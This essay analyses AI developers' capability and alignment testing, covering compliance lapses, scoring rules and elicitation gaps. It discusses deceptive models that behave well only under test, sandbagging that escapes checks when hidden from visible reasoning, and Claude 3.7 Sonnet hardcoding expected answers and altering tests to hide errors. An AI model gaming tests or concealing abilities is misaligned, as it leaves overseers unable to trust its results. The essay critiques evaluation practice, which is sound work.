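Nostalgebraist read the Claude 4 system card as describing a loop in which Anthropic runs the same alignment tests on successive snapshots of the model, uses the results to guide training, and presumably stops when enough of the tests come out well. Any model released this way has necessarily passed the tests, so passing is no longer good evidence that it is aligned. The model might have learned to behave well only in the situations the tests cover, or it might be a deceptive model that recognizes a test and behaves well in order to get released. Nostalgebraist wondered whether a company that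 had wrongly cleared such a deceptive model would have published much the same document.

Nostalgebraist also suggested that the released snapshot might have passed only by luck. If 20 badly behaved snapshots each had an independent one-in-ten chance of passing, the probability that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Snapshots from the same training run are closely related, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still rise with each extra snapshot.

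In the loop that nostalgebraist describes, each additional snapshot is another chance to find one that passes. Testing more snapshots has almost the opposite effect when Anthropic looks for dangerous abilities. It keeps the most worrying score from any snapshot, so each additional one makes a model harder to clear. Someone could accept nostalgebraist's objection in full and still want Anthropic to run its weapons tests on as many snapshots as possible.

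Two people who worked on the alignment assessment replied that the loop did not describe their work well. One said they had not iterated very hard against the assessment. The other said the team kept working until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was severe enough to justify delaying the launch. He conceded that they had not strictly separated the tests that influenced training from the rest. He also argued that early snapshots offered some protection, since a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at some stage in development.

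They agreed that the assessment was never meant to prove the model safe. One of them believed that Opus 4 was not faking good behavior during training, or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), because it lacked the ability rather than the inclination. If that is the main reason for confidence, the argument depends on knowing what Opus 4 can do. Nostalgebraist's objection then leaves Anthropic relying more heavily on its capability tests, and on having drawn out the model's abilities well when it ran them.

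### Testing since Claude 4

Anthropic tested the same mix of versions for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in 2025, and for Opus 4.6 in 2026, as it had for Claude 4. The mix consisted of several refusal-trained snapshots, several helpful-only ones and the final release candidate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, published that November, states that many of the dangerous-capability results came from whichever snapshot had scored highest, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 states the same. This made the reporting more useful, since a published score is now less likely to be low merely because the final model refused. To learn how much refusals lowered the final model's scores, a reader would also need to see them beside the helpful-only scores.

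Anthropic also used the different versions to look for sandbagging in Opus 4.6. It randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low effort, and a researcher reviewed the cases it flagged. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging. It separately examined cases in which scores had dropped sharply between earlier and later snapshots, and found nothing alarming.

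That comparison is possible only because Anthropic tests more than the final model. If Claude learned late in training to hide an ability, its score might fall while its skill at related, harmless tasks kept rising. But the check was light. If the four versions contributed equally, each supplied only about 250 transcripts, spread over many kinds of test. Anthropic acknowledged that the check could easily miss subtle sandbagging if the model never mentioned the plan in its visible reasoning.

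For some later models, Anthropic has relied on comparisons with a stronger Claude. It concluded that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no greater chemical and biological risk than Claude Mythos 5, so it gave Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8. Such comparisons can save a lot of testing, but they are fair only if testers elicit both models' abilities equally well. If they compared a carefully elicited helpful-only Mythos with an Opus that still refused or hedged, Opus could seem weak enough to be safe when it wasn't.

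## The late evaluation and other lapses Anthropic disclosed

Some of the evidence that Anthropic's testing fell short comes from Anthropic itself. On October 15, 2024, when it replaced its original policy, the company published the results of its first review of its compliance with that policy, listing four lapses. The original policy required a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to report deficiencies every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. It did not require Anthropic to disclose them to the public.

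Anthropic disclosed the lapses in a short passage of *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and in a longer compliance note on the page where it logs changes to the policy. The table is based on the note.

| What the 2023 policy asked for | What Anthropic did | Tests affected | Remedy in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months | Finished a round three days late | The "most recent" round; no model named | Interval of six months |
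| A set of five sample autonomy tasks | Used other tasks without updating the policy | Autonomy tests in the "most recent" round; no model named | No tests fixed in advance |
| Elicitation close to Anthropic's best | Left basic techniques out of some tests | "Some" tests; no model or round named | Systematic tracking of such gaps |
| A sixfold safety buffer | Did not design one domain's tests to establish it | One unnamed domain | No fixed buffer; informal forecasts |

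In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded by changing the rule. It said it had learned that its policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed a better way to track compliance.

### Which tests were affected

Up to then, Anthropic had published summaries of two rounds of tests, on Claude 3 Opus and on the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Most recent" may have referred to the Sonnet tests or to a later round that Anthropic had not written up, since another was due around September on a three-month schedule. The autonomy tasks probably changed after the Opus tests. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman's post about the new policy, compared the documents and said the Opus report still used the five original tasks.

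It is less clear which tests lacked the missing techniques. In its May 2024 report on Opus, which Stein-Perlman quotes, Anthropic called its prompting and scaffolding "likely far from optimal", especially in the weapons tests, so those tests are a reasonable guess.

Autonomy was probably not the domain that lacked a proper buffer, because Anthropic had set the pass mark for the five autonomy tasks at 50% to provide one. But Anthropic then replaced those tasks, so even this is uncertain.

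### "Slightly better" or "basic"

Anthropic wrote in the compliance note that some tests "lacked some basic elicitation techniques", such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N, in which the model produces several answers and the tester keeps the best. The company wrote in the announcement that it "may have been able to elicit slightly better model performance" with "standard techniques" like these.

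The first wording describes what the testers left out, while the second describes how the omission might have affected the results and adds that the effect was slight. Anthropic reported no measurement to support this in either place. It could have rerun a few of the tests with the techniques included and published the difference. In the note, it claimed only that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and Stein-Perlman doubted even that.

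"Slightly" may be right for tests that ask only for facts, where room to reason helps a model little. It can help a lot on problems with many steps, and it was one of the things that helped GPT-4 Turbo in Naptime. An outsider who doesn't know which of Anthropic's tests were affected can't tell which kind they were.

Under the 2023 standard, this lapse was a clearer failure than a missed refinement, since a test without a basic technique can hardly be "close to our best". Someone who read only the announcement could easily overlook this. Of the four lapses, this one most directly affects whether a low score was meaningful.

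Anthropic also described the other points more mildly in the announcement than in the note. In the announcement, it presented the change of autonomy tasks as a lack of clarity about how and where to note such changes, whereas in the note it conceded that the policy could be read as requiring a formal update. The announcement doesn't mention the missing buffer, which concerned Anthropic's margin for error, although Anthropic introduced the list with "These included" and so did not claim it was complete.

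Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk and gave three reasons in its announcement: its teams used the three extra days to improve the tests, the replacement tasks gave a more accurate assessment than the placeholders, and its methods still showed that the models were far enough from the thresholds. The first two are plausible, although outsiders have only Anthropic's word for them. The third is a weaker defense of the missing techniques, because the scores that showed a safe distance may have come from tests run without them. It could still hold if the distance was very large.

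Since the October 2024 policy, calling a lapse minor has affected how soon the board learns of it. Under that policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to notify the board promptly of any breach that posed a material risk, but could wait to report a minimal-risk breach in a quarterly summary.

### A longer interval and no fixed buffer

In the domain without a proper buffer, Anthropic had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered this acceptable for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. But smooth improvement can still be fast, and the June 2024 Sonnet was much better at coding yet had not triggered new tests.

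The three-day delay looks trivial beside the failure to use basic techniques. Anthropic's complaint that the three-month schedule left too little time for thorough testing is believable, since testers in a hurry could be expected to miss such techniques. The drawback of doubling the interval is that a model has longer to improve between tests.

Anthropic's own figures give a rough idea of that cost. In a footnote to the October 2024 policy, Anthropic estimated informally that improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds, are worth a threefold increase in effective compute per year. Stein-Perlman thought this might be too high. Taking it at face value, the gain over different periods would be:

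- three days: 3^(3/365), or about 1.01 times
- three months: 3^(1/4), or about 1.3 times
- six months: 3^(1/2), or about 1.7 times

The new policy tracks effective compute during the main training run, so these gains come on top of it. A new model could fall just short of the fourfold trigger and also benefit from nearly a full interval of later improvements. With the three-month interval, its total gain would be about 5.3 times (4 × roughly 1.3), which is within the old sixfold buffer. With the six-month interval, it would be about 6.9 times, which exceeds the buffer. These figures are averages, and the abilities that matter may grow faster or slower, but on this estimate the longer interval made far more difference than the late evaluation.

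In the new policy, Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with a promise to make informal forecasts of how much scores would rise with further training and elicitation before the next round of testing. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment early.

### When the six months run out

Stein-Perlman accepted the six-month interval for the time being but objected to the word "routinely" in the new policy. Anthropic would "routinely" carry out a preliminary assessment, a quick check of whether a model had reached the six-month or the fourfold trigger for full tests, but the policy did not specify how often. He wanted a plain commitment to full tests at least every six months.

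Evan Hubinger, who heads Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team and was commenting in a personal capacity, found the complaint contradictory because he read it as asking for something the policy already contained. Stein-Perlman replied that if Anthropic checked every two months, for example, it might check at five and a half months, find that no full test was due, and not check again until seven and a half months.

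Another commenter understood the change differently. They thought the old rule required each round of testing to finish within three months of the end of the last one. That would be awkward for a company that doesn't know how long a round will take, and presumably explained the three-day overrun. The new rule set a deadline for starting a round. The commenter thought this very reasonable, but pointed out that Anthropic then couldn't quite say it would complete a full assessment every six months.

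The policy narrows the gap elsewhere by saying that testing and the decision based on it should "ideally" be complete within about a month of reaching either trigger. In Stein-Perlman's example, Anthropic should therefore have finished by about month seven, two weeks before the check that would have shown it needed to begin. To meet this target, it would have to check more often than every two months. But because the policy says "ideally", missing the target would not clearly break it.

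Stein-Perlman agreed that Anthropic surely intended no more than six months, and he wasn't very worried that it would test too rarely. He mainly wanted commitments that outsiders could state and compare. He also had in mind the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is skeptical of catastrophic risk. A policy passes if it would still be strong enough at a company run by someone with LeCun's views. A word like "routinely" leads to frequent testing only if the people applying it already want to test often.

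### The dispute over the autonomy tasks

The 2023 policy is unclear about whether Anthropic was free to change its autonomy tasks. Anthropic had called the five tasks placeholders, but it had also said that changes to the policy needed board approval, and it gave "slightly modifying the set of evaluations" as an example of the changes it expected. Anthropic was fairly candid in conceding that the text could be read against it.

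Stein-Perlman made a more serious accusation, about what a passing score on the tasks meant. The main text of the policy classed a model as ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own, "as defined by 50% aggregate success rate" on the listed tasks, and he took this score to be the red line. In its report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic had treated the same score as a yellow line, which a model could reach without automatically needing stricter safeguards. He thought the company had misdescribed its own rule and should have amended it openly.

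He took Anthropic's disclosure about the replaced tasks as acknowledging this issue, but rejected the company's claim that the policy had been ambiguous. He wrote that he would have called the claim a lie, except that the Anthropic staff he had spoken to seemed genuinely not to understand the problem. Still, he noted that Claude had not reached the threshold and called the underlying issue "not huge".

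Hubinger replied that the difference was one of terminology. People inside Anthropic used "yellow line" for the score beyond which they could no longer rule out the red-line ability, and that score triggered the next safety level. Stein-Perlman was not persuaded.

Another commenter then read the policy and concluded that Hubinger was basically right, though the text was confusing. In the appendix on autonomy, Anthropic had called the tasks examples and the tests "warning sign evaluations". The commenter therefore took the real threshold to be succeeding on more than half of a whole class of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. The five listed tasks were only a first attempt at sampling that class. On this reading, Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy when it called a score on the sample a yellow line.

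Stein-Perlman withdrew the charge and apologized. He moved the original criticism to a footnote, marked it as wrong, and said he thought he had corrected it everywhere he had publicly made it. The retraction seems right, because Anthropic had said in the same appendix that it chose the 50% mark to implement the safety buffer that a yellow line is meant to provide.

The same commenter also found a problem that the retraction doesn't remove. With five tasks, a model must pass at least three to reach 50%. Suppose the five are a fair sample and a model's results on them are independent. A model that can pass exactly half of all such tasks, which puts it right at the red line, has an even chance of passing two or fewer and staying below the yellow line. For a model that can pass 60% of such tasks, the chance is still about 32%. So a model could easily have become dangerous without reaching this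 yellow line. The commenter suggested that Anthropic may have been relying on its generous definition of a pass, one success in ten tries, to make up for this. If not, the commenter argued, Anthropic must have thought the five tasks were unusually easy for their class and should have said so in the Opus report.

The October 2024 policy made the argument largely moot. Anthropic turned the autonomy threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further tests. It said it no longer believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, required ASL-3 safeguards.

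### Disclosures since 2024

In the same policy, Anthropic promised to periodically release information about internal reports of possible noncompliance and to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its main procedures. As of late May 2026, its public log lists no further lapse in testing and no findings from such a review. The testers may have followed the rules, but looser rules are also harder to break. A round that finished three days late would have gone unnoticed under a policy in which the deadline was "ideally" within "about a month".

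Anthropic listed no change to the six-month interval in its 2025 revisions. Version 3 moved the fixed timetable from tests to Risk Reports, which Anthropic committed to publishing every three to six months. The annual outside review of procedures remains, although GovAI notes that the new arrangements still rely largely on self-reporting. In March 2026, Anthropic published an expanded internal policy on noncompliance, which lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

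Later complaints and disclosures have mostly concerned other parts of the policy. In 2026 the forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argued that the company had missed a reporting deadline for Claude Mythos, because its launch partners had access weeks before the public announcement. The post did not allege that Anthropic tested the model late or badly.

Anthropic disclosed a larger failure in one of its Risk Reports. The company had left a safeguard switched off for people working at its vendors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the chats for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

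In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) found Anthropic's August 2026 report more forthcoming than he had expected. He would have predicted mistakes at least as bad, but not that Anthropic would choose to disclose them all. He says his favorable view assumes that the company did not silently leave out the worst ones.

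## One attempt or several

Best-of-N gives a model several attempts at a task and keeps the best one. It is one of the techniques that Anthropic admitted in 2024 to leaving out of some tests. Extra attempts can raise a score a lot without any change to the model, so a score means little unless readers know how many attempts the testers allowed. In one of its main autonomy tests, Anthropic went from ten attempts per task to effectively one, and Stein-Perlman objected.

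### How extra attempts raise a score

For tasks that a model either solves or doesn't, testers often report pass@k, the share of tasks it solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 30 |
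|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Extra attempts help most on tasks that a model occasionally completes. If the model can't do a task at all, more attempts won't raise its score above zero.

Other tasks have graded scores, such as how much faster a program runs after the model has worked on it. A hypothetical model that has a 10% chance of scoring 0.8 on each attempt, and otherwise scores 0, averages 0.08. In ten attempts, its best score will be 0.8 about 65% of the time, so its best score averages 0.52. The tester can find the best attempt with the scoring program, but a user who can't tell which of the ten outputs is best must choose at random and averages 0.08.

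In a test described in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic asked the model to speed up a program for training AI models. In one run, the model made the program seven times faster, compared with about four times for the human reference solution. It then kept making changes, broke some of the calculations, and hid the errors by writing the expected answers into the code. The final program was also slower than the earlier version. A user who had tested and saved each version would have kept the sevenfold improvement instead of ending up with the final program.

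Developers can also automate the choice of the best answer. The LessWrong post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* reports that, when Anthropic launched the model, it had the model write 256 answers to each question in two science and mathematics benchmarks and used a learned scoring model to pick the best. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 78.2% with one attempt to 84.8% with several, according to figures reproduced in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025).

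### From one success in ten to an average

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic counted one success in ten tries as a pass, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate "can likely be easily improved to achieve a much higher success rate". This argument is about what the model could do after more work, so it applies however many tries an attacker would get. It fits reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so needs the model to succeed sometimes. Anthropic kept the rule in a later evaluations report, which a commenter quotes under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

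For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used SWE-bench Verified, a public set of bug reports from real Python projects. The model has to write a fix that passes unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. Anthropic chose the 42 valid tasks estimated to take an engineer at least an hour, and set the threshold at an average pass rate above 50% over ten runs. Claude solved an average of 9.65 of the 42 tasks, or 23%, over 20 runs.

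The "ten runs" in this threshold make the average more precise, but the measure is still pass@1. A model that solves a task once in ten tries earns a tenth of a point, instead of the full point it would have earned under the 2023 rule.

Stein-Perlman thought that 50% was too high a threshold for pass@1, and a rough calculation supports him. Under the old rule, a model that was equally good at every task could be expected to pass half of them once its success rate per attempt reached about 6.7%, because 1 − 0.933^10 is about 0.5. Under the new rule, its success rate would have to reach 50%, which is more than seven times as high. Real models are much better at some tasks than at others, which narrows the gap. If a model solved some tasks every time and the rest never, the two rules would give the same score.

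For the same reason, readers can't tell from the 23% average whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have reached 50% under the old rule. Ten attempts would leave its score at about 23% if it solved the same ten or so tasks in every run and none of the others, but would raise it to about 93% if it had a 23% chance on every task. In an intermediate case, it might solve four tasks every time, 19 tasks 30% of the time and the other 19 never. It would then average 9.7 tasks per run, very close to what Anthropic measured, and under the old rule it would pass 22 or 23 of the 42 on average, just over half. Anthropic had 20 runs of data, so it could have calculated the pass@10 figure and published it beside the average.

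The answer is clearer for another test in the same card, in which the model had to write an efficient program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. Anthropic set the threshold at success in 20% of trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4 of 30, or 13%, which Anthropic described as below the threshold but close to it. This rate is above the 10% that Anthropic had once considered easy to improve. If its true success rate were 13%, the model would have had about a 76% chance of passing this task under the old rule.

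Anthropic used repeated attempts elsewhere in the same round of testing. It gave Claude up to 30 tries on most of its hacking challenges and reported using best-of-N in all of its biological tests. According to the LessWrong post on the launch, Anthropic produced its higher published score on SWE-bench Verified by generating many solutions, discarding those that failed the visible tests and picking the best of the rest. It could presumably have used the same method for the safety test.

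Stein-Perlman called the switch to pass@1 ironic but not necessarily a huge deal. He added that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed, and that he couldn't yet state that person's view to their satisfaction. He didn't give their argument, but the system card suggests one. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could "reliably" do most of the tasks that take one of its entry-level engineers two to eight hours, and a model that succeeds one time in ten would not meet that standard. Some of the selected tasks also take only an hour or two, so failing them is stronger evidence of inability than failing only longer ones.

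This is a fair reading of the final threshold, which concerns replacing a researcher, but it is less convincing for an early checkpoint. A false alarm there would only have led Anthropic to do some further testing, while a missed alarm could have left it without the warning the checkpoint was meant to give.

### DeepMind's recalculated score

Google DeepMind's testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much the scoring rule can matter. DeepMind ran the model on most of RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning engineering tasks. According to Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15, then recalculated the same model's score to allow for multiple attempts and got about 0.72.

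In the version of its model card updated on May 9, 2025, Google gives the score as 0.73, recalculated using METR's methodology. Google does not separate the effect of the extra attempts from other differences between the two methods, so repeated attempts may not account for the whole rise. They probably account for much of it, because Google also notes that Gemini usually made small to moderate progress but occasionally matched or beat the reference solution over multiple attempts. A best-of-N score keeps those occasional successes instead of averaging them with the weaker attempts.

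Google did not change its conclusion after the recalculation. The updated card still puts the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on average, and still cites the model's "poor median performance" as grounds for thinking that Gemini could not automate or greatly speed up a significant part of AI research. A low median shows that Gemini was unreliable, but it is weak evidence that the model could not greatly speed up a company's research, because the company could run it many times and keep whatever worked.

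### Who gets ten tries

Stein-Perlman argues that several attempts should count because real users can often try again or easily pick the best of several outputs. This is true of much programming. A developer who wants faster code can run ten versions and time them.

How many attempts a hacker gets depends on the target. In the Claude 3.7 system card, Anthropic describes attacks on web applications as forgiving, because the attacker can test them locally and failure has few consequences. It also notes that real systems tend to resist repeated intrusion attempts. An attacker with a copy of the target's software can fail privately many times before using an exploit that works, but without a copy, the first failure may alert the defenders.

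A novice may have no easy way to check whether a plan for a biological weapon would work. Anthropic had people spend up to 12 hours drafting a plan to acquire such a weapon, some of them with a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had no safeguards. Even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anyone who can't find the fatal mistake in one plan will have trouble choosing among ten, and testing each plan in practice would take time and materials and risk discovery. An expert could judge the plans better but would also need less help.

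Being able to check whether an attempt worked matters even more when a task has many steps. One of Anthropic's virology tests has 13 subtasks, and success requires getting all of them right. A hypothetical model with an 80% chance at each subtask would complete all 13 only about 5% of the time (0.8^13) without checks. With the same model, a user who could tell when a subtask had failed and allowed up to three tries at each would raise the chance per subtask to 99.2% and the chance of finishing to about 90%.

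A check can also be wrong. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), AI agents working on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects often wrote code that worked but couldn't be used as it was because of problems such as poor test coverage or formatting. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed solutions by several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and would have rejected many that passed the automatic tests.

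More attempts make this problem worse. If a model can't do a task but gets a bad answer past the tests 5% of the time, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false success in ten attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned the expected test values or altered the tests, typically after several attempts at a real solution had failed. Pass@10 can therefore overstate ability, and evaluators need to read the successful attempts as much as the failed ones. Some of the maintainers' objections would matter little to an attacker, though, since malicious code doesn't have to be tidy.

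Cost is another constraint. If a user spent about $1,000 on each attempt, the limit in the 2023 policy, and 10% of attempts succeeded, one success would cost $10,000 on average. Hiring a human expert for the task would cost a tenth of that. If attempts were cheap enough, using the model would cost less than hiring the expert.

These limits don't refute Anthropic's original reason for the one-in-ten rule. Someone who stole the weights could practice on a copy of the target, train the model on its occasional successes, and then need only one attempt on the real target. If Anthropic believed in 2025 that a 10% success rate was no longer easy to improve, it could have said so when it dropped the rule. Pass@10 seems the safer measure for a test meant to rule out misuse of a stolen model, provided someone checks that the successes are real.

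### How many trials are enough

Stein-Perlman also complained that Anthropic reported "weirdly small" numbers of trials. One task had only four, although the scores varied widely between trials.

Running only a few trials is a problem whichever measure the testers choose. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts has about a 24% chance (0.7^4) of failing four in a row, which testers could easily mistake for inability. On a graded task, the typical error in an average of four trials is half the typical variation between single trials, compared with less than a fifth for 30 trials. Four trials also can't show directly how good the best of ten would be.

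The complaint doesn't apply to the SWE-bench result, which is based on 20 runs of 42 tasks. But even 30 trials can fail to settle a close result. On the task of removing duplicates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in four of 30 trials, which is below the 20% threshold, but a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would succeed four times or fewer about a quarter of the time.

### Autonomy tests in 2026

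Anthropic kept the hard subset of SWE-bench Verified among its autonomy tests for Claude 4, but by February 2026 the number of attempts mattered much less to its decisions about autonomy. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Claude had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, meaning its scores were too high for the tests to rule anything out. More attempts could only have raised those scores. Anthropic instead relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members to judge that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers.

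## Tools, scaffolding and time budgets

Even on a single attempt, a model's score depends on the tools it has, the scaffold around it and how long it can keep working. Stein-Perlman's main evidence that Anthropic fell short on these is a comparison of scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. On part of the set, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 from the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. Stein-Perlman points out in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* that METR had previously got 0.51 from the latter model on the same tasks.

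Anthropic's scores for the two Claude models are only 0.03 apart, which the company described as "within the noise". The two organizations' scores for the same model are 0.30 apart, so the score depended far more on which organization ran the test than on which Claude model was tested. Stein-Perlman blames Anthropic's elicitation for the gap. But the organizations may also have calculated their scores differently, which could produce a large gap even if they elicited the model's capabilities equally well.

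### How RE-Bench works

Each RE-Bench task is a machine-learning problem on which a solution can keep getting better, such as making a program run faster. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), a report on a Chinese model, explains that a high score takes experimentation, skill at writing code and efficient use of computing power. The full set has seven tasks. In Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the company reports results on modified versions of four:

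- speeding up a running-total calculation on a graphics chip
- getting a language model to solve contest problems in the programming language Rust
- training a model to fill in missing words using a restricted set of operations
- repairing a model with faulty embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words

A score of 0 means the model did no better than the solution it started with, and 1 means it matched an expert's solution. In a simplified example, the starting program takes ten seconds and the expert's version takes four. A model that cuts the time to seven seconds has made half of the expert's improvement and scores 0.5. If it gets down to two seconds, it scores about 1.33.

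Most experts don't reach 1 in a working day. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 people with professional machine-learning experience, who could use language models for help. They averaged 0.64. Anthropic's 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a little over a third of that average, and METR's 0.51 for the older model is about four-fifths. These fractions are rough because the human average isn't limited to the four tasks Anthropic used. METR also asked the experts to aim for good scores at both two and eight hours, which it thought might have lowered their scores.

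Anthropic called its result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet "well below human performance", which is fair for a score of 0.24 but would be a stretch for 0.51.

### Two ways to run the same tasks

METR gives a model a total time budget for each task. With DeepSeek-V3, it divided that time into half-hour runs, each starting from scratch, and kept the best result. The one-hour score was the better of two runs, and the two-hour score was the best of four. At that rate, an eight-hour score would be the best of 16. METR used different scaffolds and numbers of runs for other models, so it may not have used these settings for Claude's score of 0.51.

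| | METR | Anthropic, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The original versions, usually leaving out one of the seven | Modified versions of four |
| Scaffold | Chosen for each model; for DeepSeek-V3, one called AIDE | Tools, self-reflection and external memory across the autonomy tests; no scaffold named for RE-Bench |
| Time | Half-hour runs for DeepSeek-V3, within a fixed total | No limit given |
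| Runs per task | At least four for nearly all models | Apparently as few as four on one task |
| Score | Best of several runs | Average, with one attempt per run |

Most of the differences in a table like this favor METR's score. METR kept the best run, which can only raise the score, and also searched for a scaffold that suited each model. The one clear unknown is how long Anthropic let each run continue. If it was eight hours, Claude had far longer per attempt than in METR's half-hour runs, and the low average would be more surprising.

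### How much of the gap comes from scoring

If the upgraded 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.21 per run, whoever tested it, and its scores on each task followed a bell curve, the best of 16 runs would typically be about 1.77 standard deviations above the average. A standard deviation of 0.17 would then be enough to raise the score from 0.21 to 0.51. With the best of four runs, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.29. Both figures are plausible because, as Stein-Perlman himself noted, scores on these tasks varied widely between trials. Switching to METR's method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by almost 0.6, nearly twice the gap in Claude's case.

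Scoring probably accounts for much of the gap, and possibly all of it. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence of a bad scaffold or bad prompts than it first appears.

This defends Anthropic less than it might seem to, because deciding how to spend a fixed amount of time is also part of elicitation. Splitting eight hours into short runs takes no special skill. METR settled on half-hour runs for DeepSeek-V3 after a little experimentation, and an attacker or a rival company could do the same.

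METR did recognize one case where picking the best run would be unfair. It left out a task about scaling laws, which predict how a model will perform as it grows, because models often did well by guessing lucky numbers. In real research, nobody could pick out the lucky guess without already knowing the answer. None of Anthropic's four tasks has this problem to the same degree, since a researcher can measure a program's speed or a trained model's accuracy.

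Anthropic attributed the mismatch to "internal infrastructural differences" and said it aimed to reduce them in a future release. It did not describe the differences or mention METR's 0.51. Different hardware could plausibly affect a score that depends on how fast a program runs, and Anthropic's changes to the tasks might have made them harder. But a reader can't tell from Anthropic's explanation whether Claude would have scored 0.25 or 0.50 on METR's set-up.

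Stein-Perlman found the explanation disappointing. He assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though he allowed that there might be a good reason for it, and thought Anthropic should explain either way. In an earlier version of the criticism, he acknowledged that how METR reported its results seemed complicated and that he had not investigated it. His figures are better grounds for requesting an explanation than for assuming that Anthropic's elicitation was worse.

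Anthropic could have answered much of the question with its own data by scoring the best of several runs on each task and publishing the result beside the average. A result near 0.5 would have pointed to scoring as the cause. If it had stayed near 0.3, the likelier causes would have been METR's scaffold and prompts, or the changes to the tasks.

METR also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to PulseAugur's *METR finds Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows strong AI R&D capabilities*, a machine-written news summary, the model performed about as well as human experts on part of RE-Bench when it had enough time. If the summary is accurate, readers of Anthropic's card got a much less impressive picture of the model than METR did. The summary gives no scores, so it's unclear how much of that gap came from scoring.

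### Failures that a user could fix

A model can also fail a task for reasons that have little to do with the ability under test. It may solve a problem but put the answer in the wrong format, or give up with most of its time unused. Evaluators call these spurious failures. Stein-Perlman argues that they make reported scores too low because real users can fix such problems, for example by telling the model to keep going.

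METR's work on DeepSeek-V3 describes several failures that are harder to classify. The model sometimes repeated the same action very many times, occasionally invented output for commands that had produced none, and misread its own scores because of arithmetic mistakes. METR suspected that basic agent training could significantly improve the model's performance.

Repeating an action looks like a spurious failure, since a scaffold could detect the loop and interrupt it. The arithmetic mistakes are real weaknesses, but a user could get around them by giving the model a calculator. If a realistic attacker could easily fix a failure, it shouldn't count in a safety test as evidence that the model is safe, even if it reflects a real weakness.

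Roughly 70% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on the hard SWE-bench tasks would have to be spurious for it to reach Anthropic's 50% threshold. Claude solved an average of 9.65 of the 42 tasks and failed the other 32.35. Suppose spurious failures were equally likely on every task and an evaluator removed them from the count. Claude would reach the threshold if the evaluator removed about 23 failures, which would leave about 19.3 tasks. The real requirement is probably higher, because long, difficult tasks offer more chances for something to go wrong, and Claude might have failed many of those anyway.

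That would be a lot for a system whose developers had been reading failed transcripts and revising their prompts, as Anthropic says it did. It is possible with a new model and a hurried tester. METR said it could not confidently put an upper limit on the abilities of an early version of OpenAI's o1 that it had tested, because a little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

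Testers can make the opposite mistake by discarding too many failures. METR ignored runs that ended in server errors and warned that this could inflate a model's score if the model's carelessness had caused some of the crashes. Anthropic plotted its RE-Bench results for "non-failing trials" only and did not explain what counted as failing or whether the 0.24 average also left out the failing trials. If the average counted failures as zeros and a fifth of the runs had failed, leaving them out would have raised it to about 0.30.

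Testers can look for models that give up early by recording when a model stops. US AISI (2024), the American government's AI safety institute, did this when it tested the upgraded 3.5 Sonnet before release. Its technical report shows the distributions of the number of messages the model used before submitting an answer and of the time its tools took to run. If failed runs tend to end after a few messages, the testers should at least try telling the model to check its work and continue.

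### Tools for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

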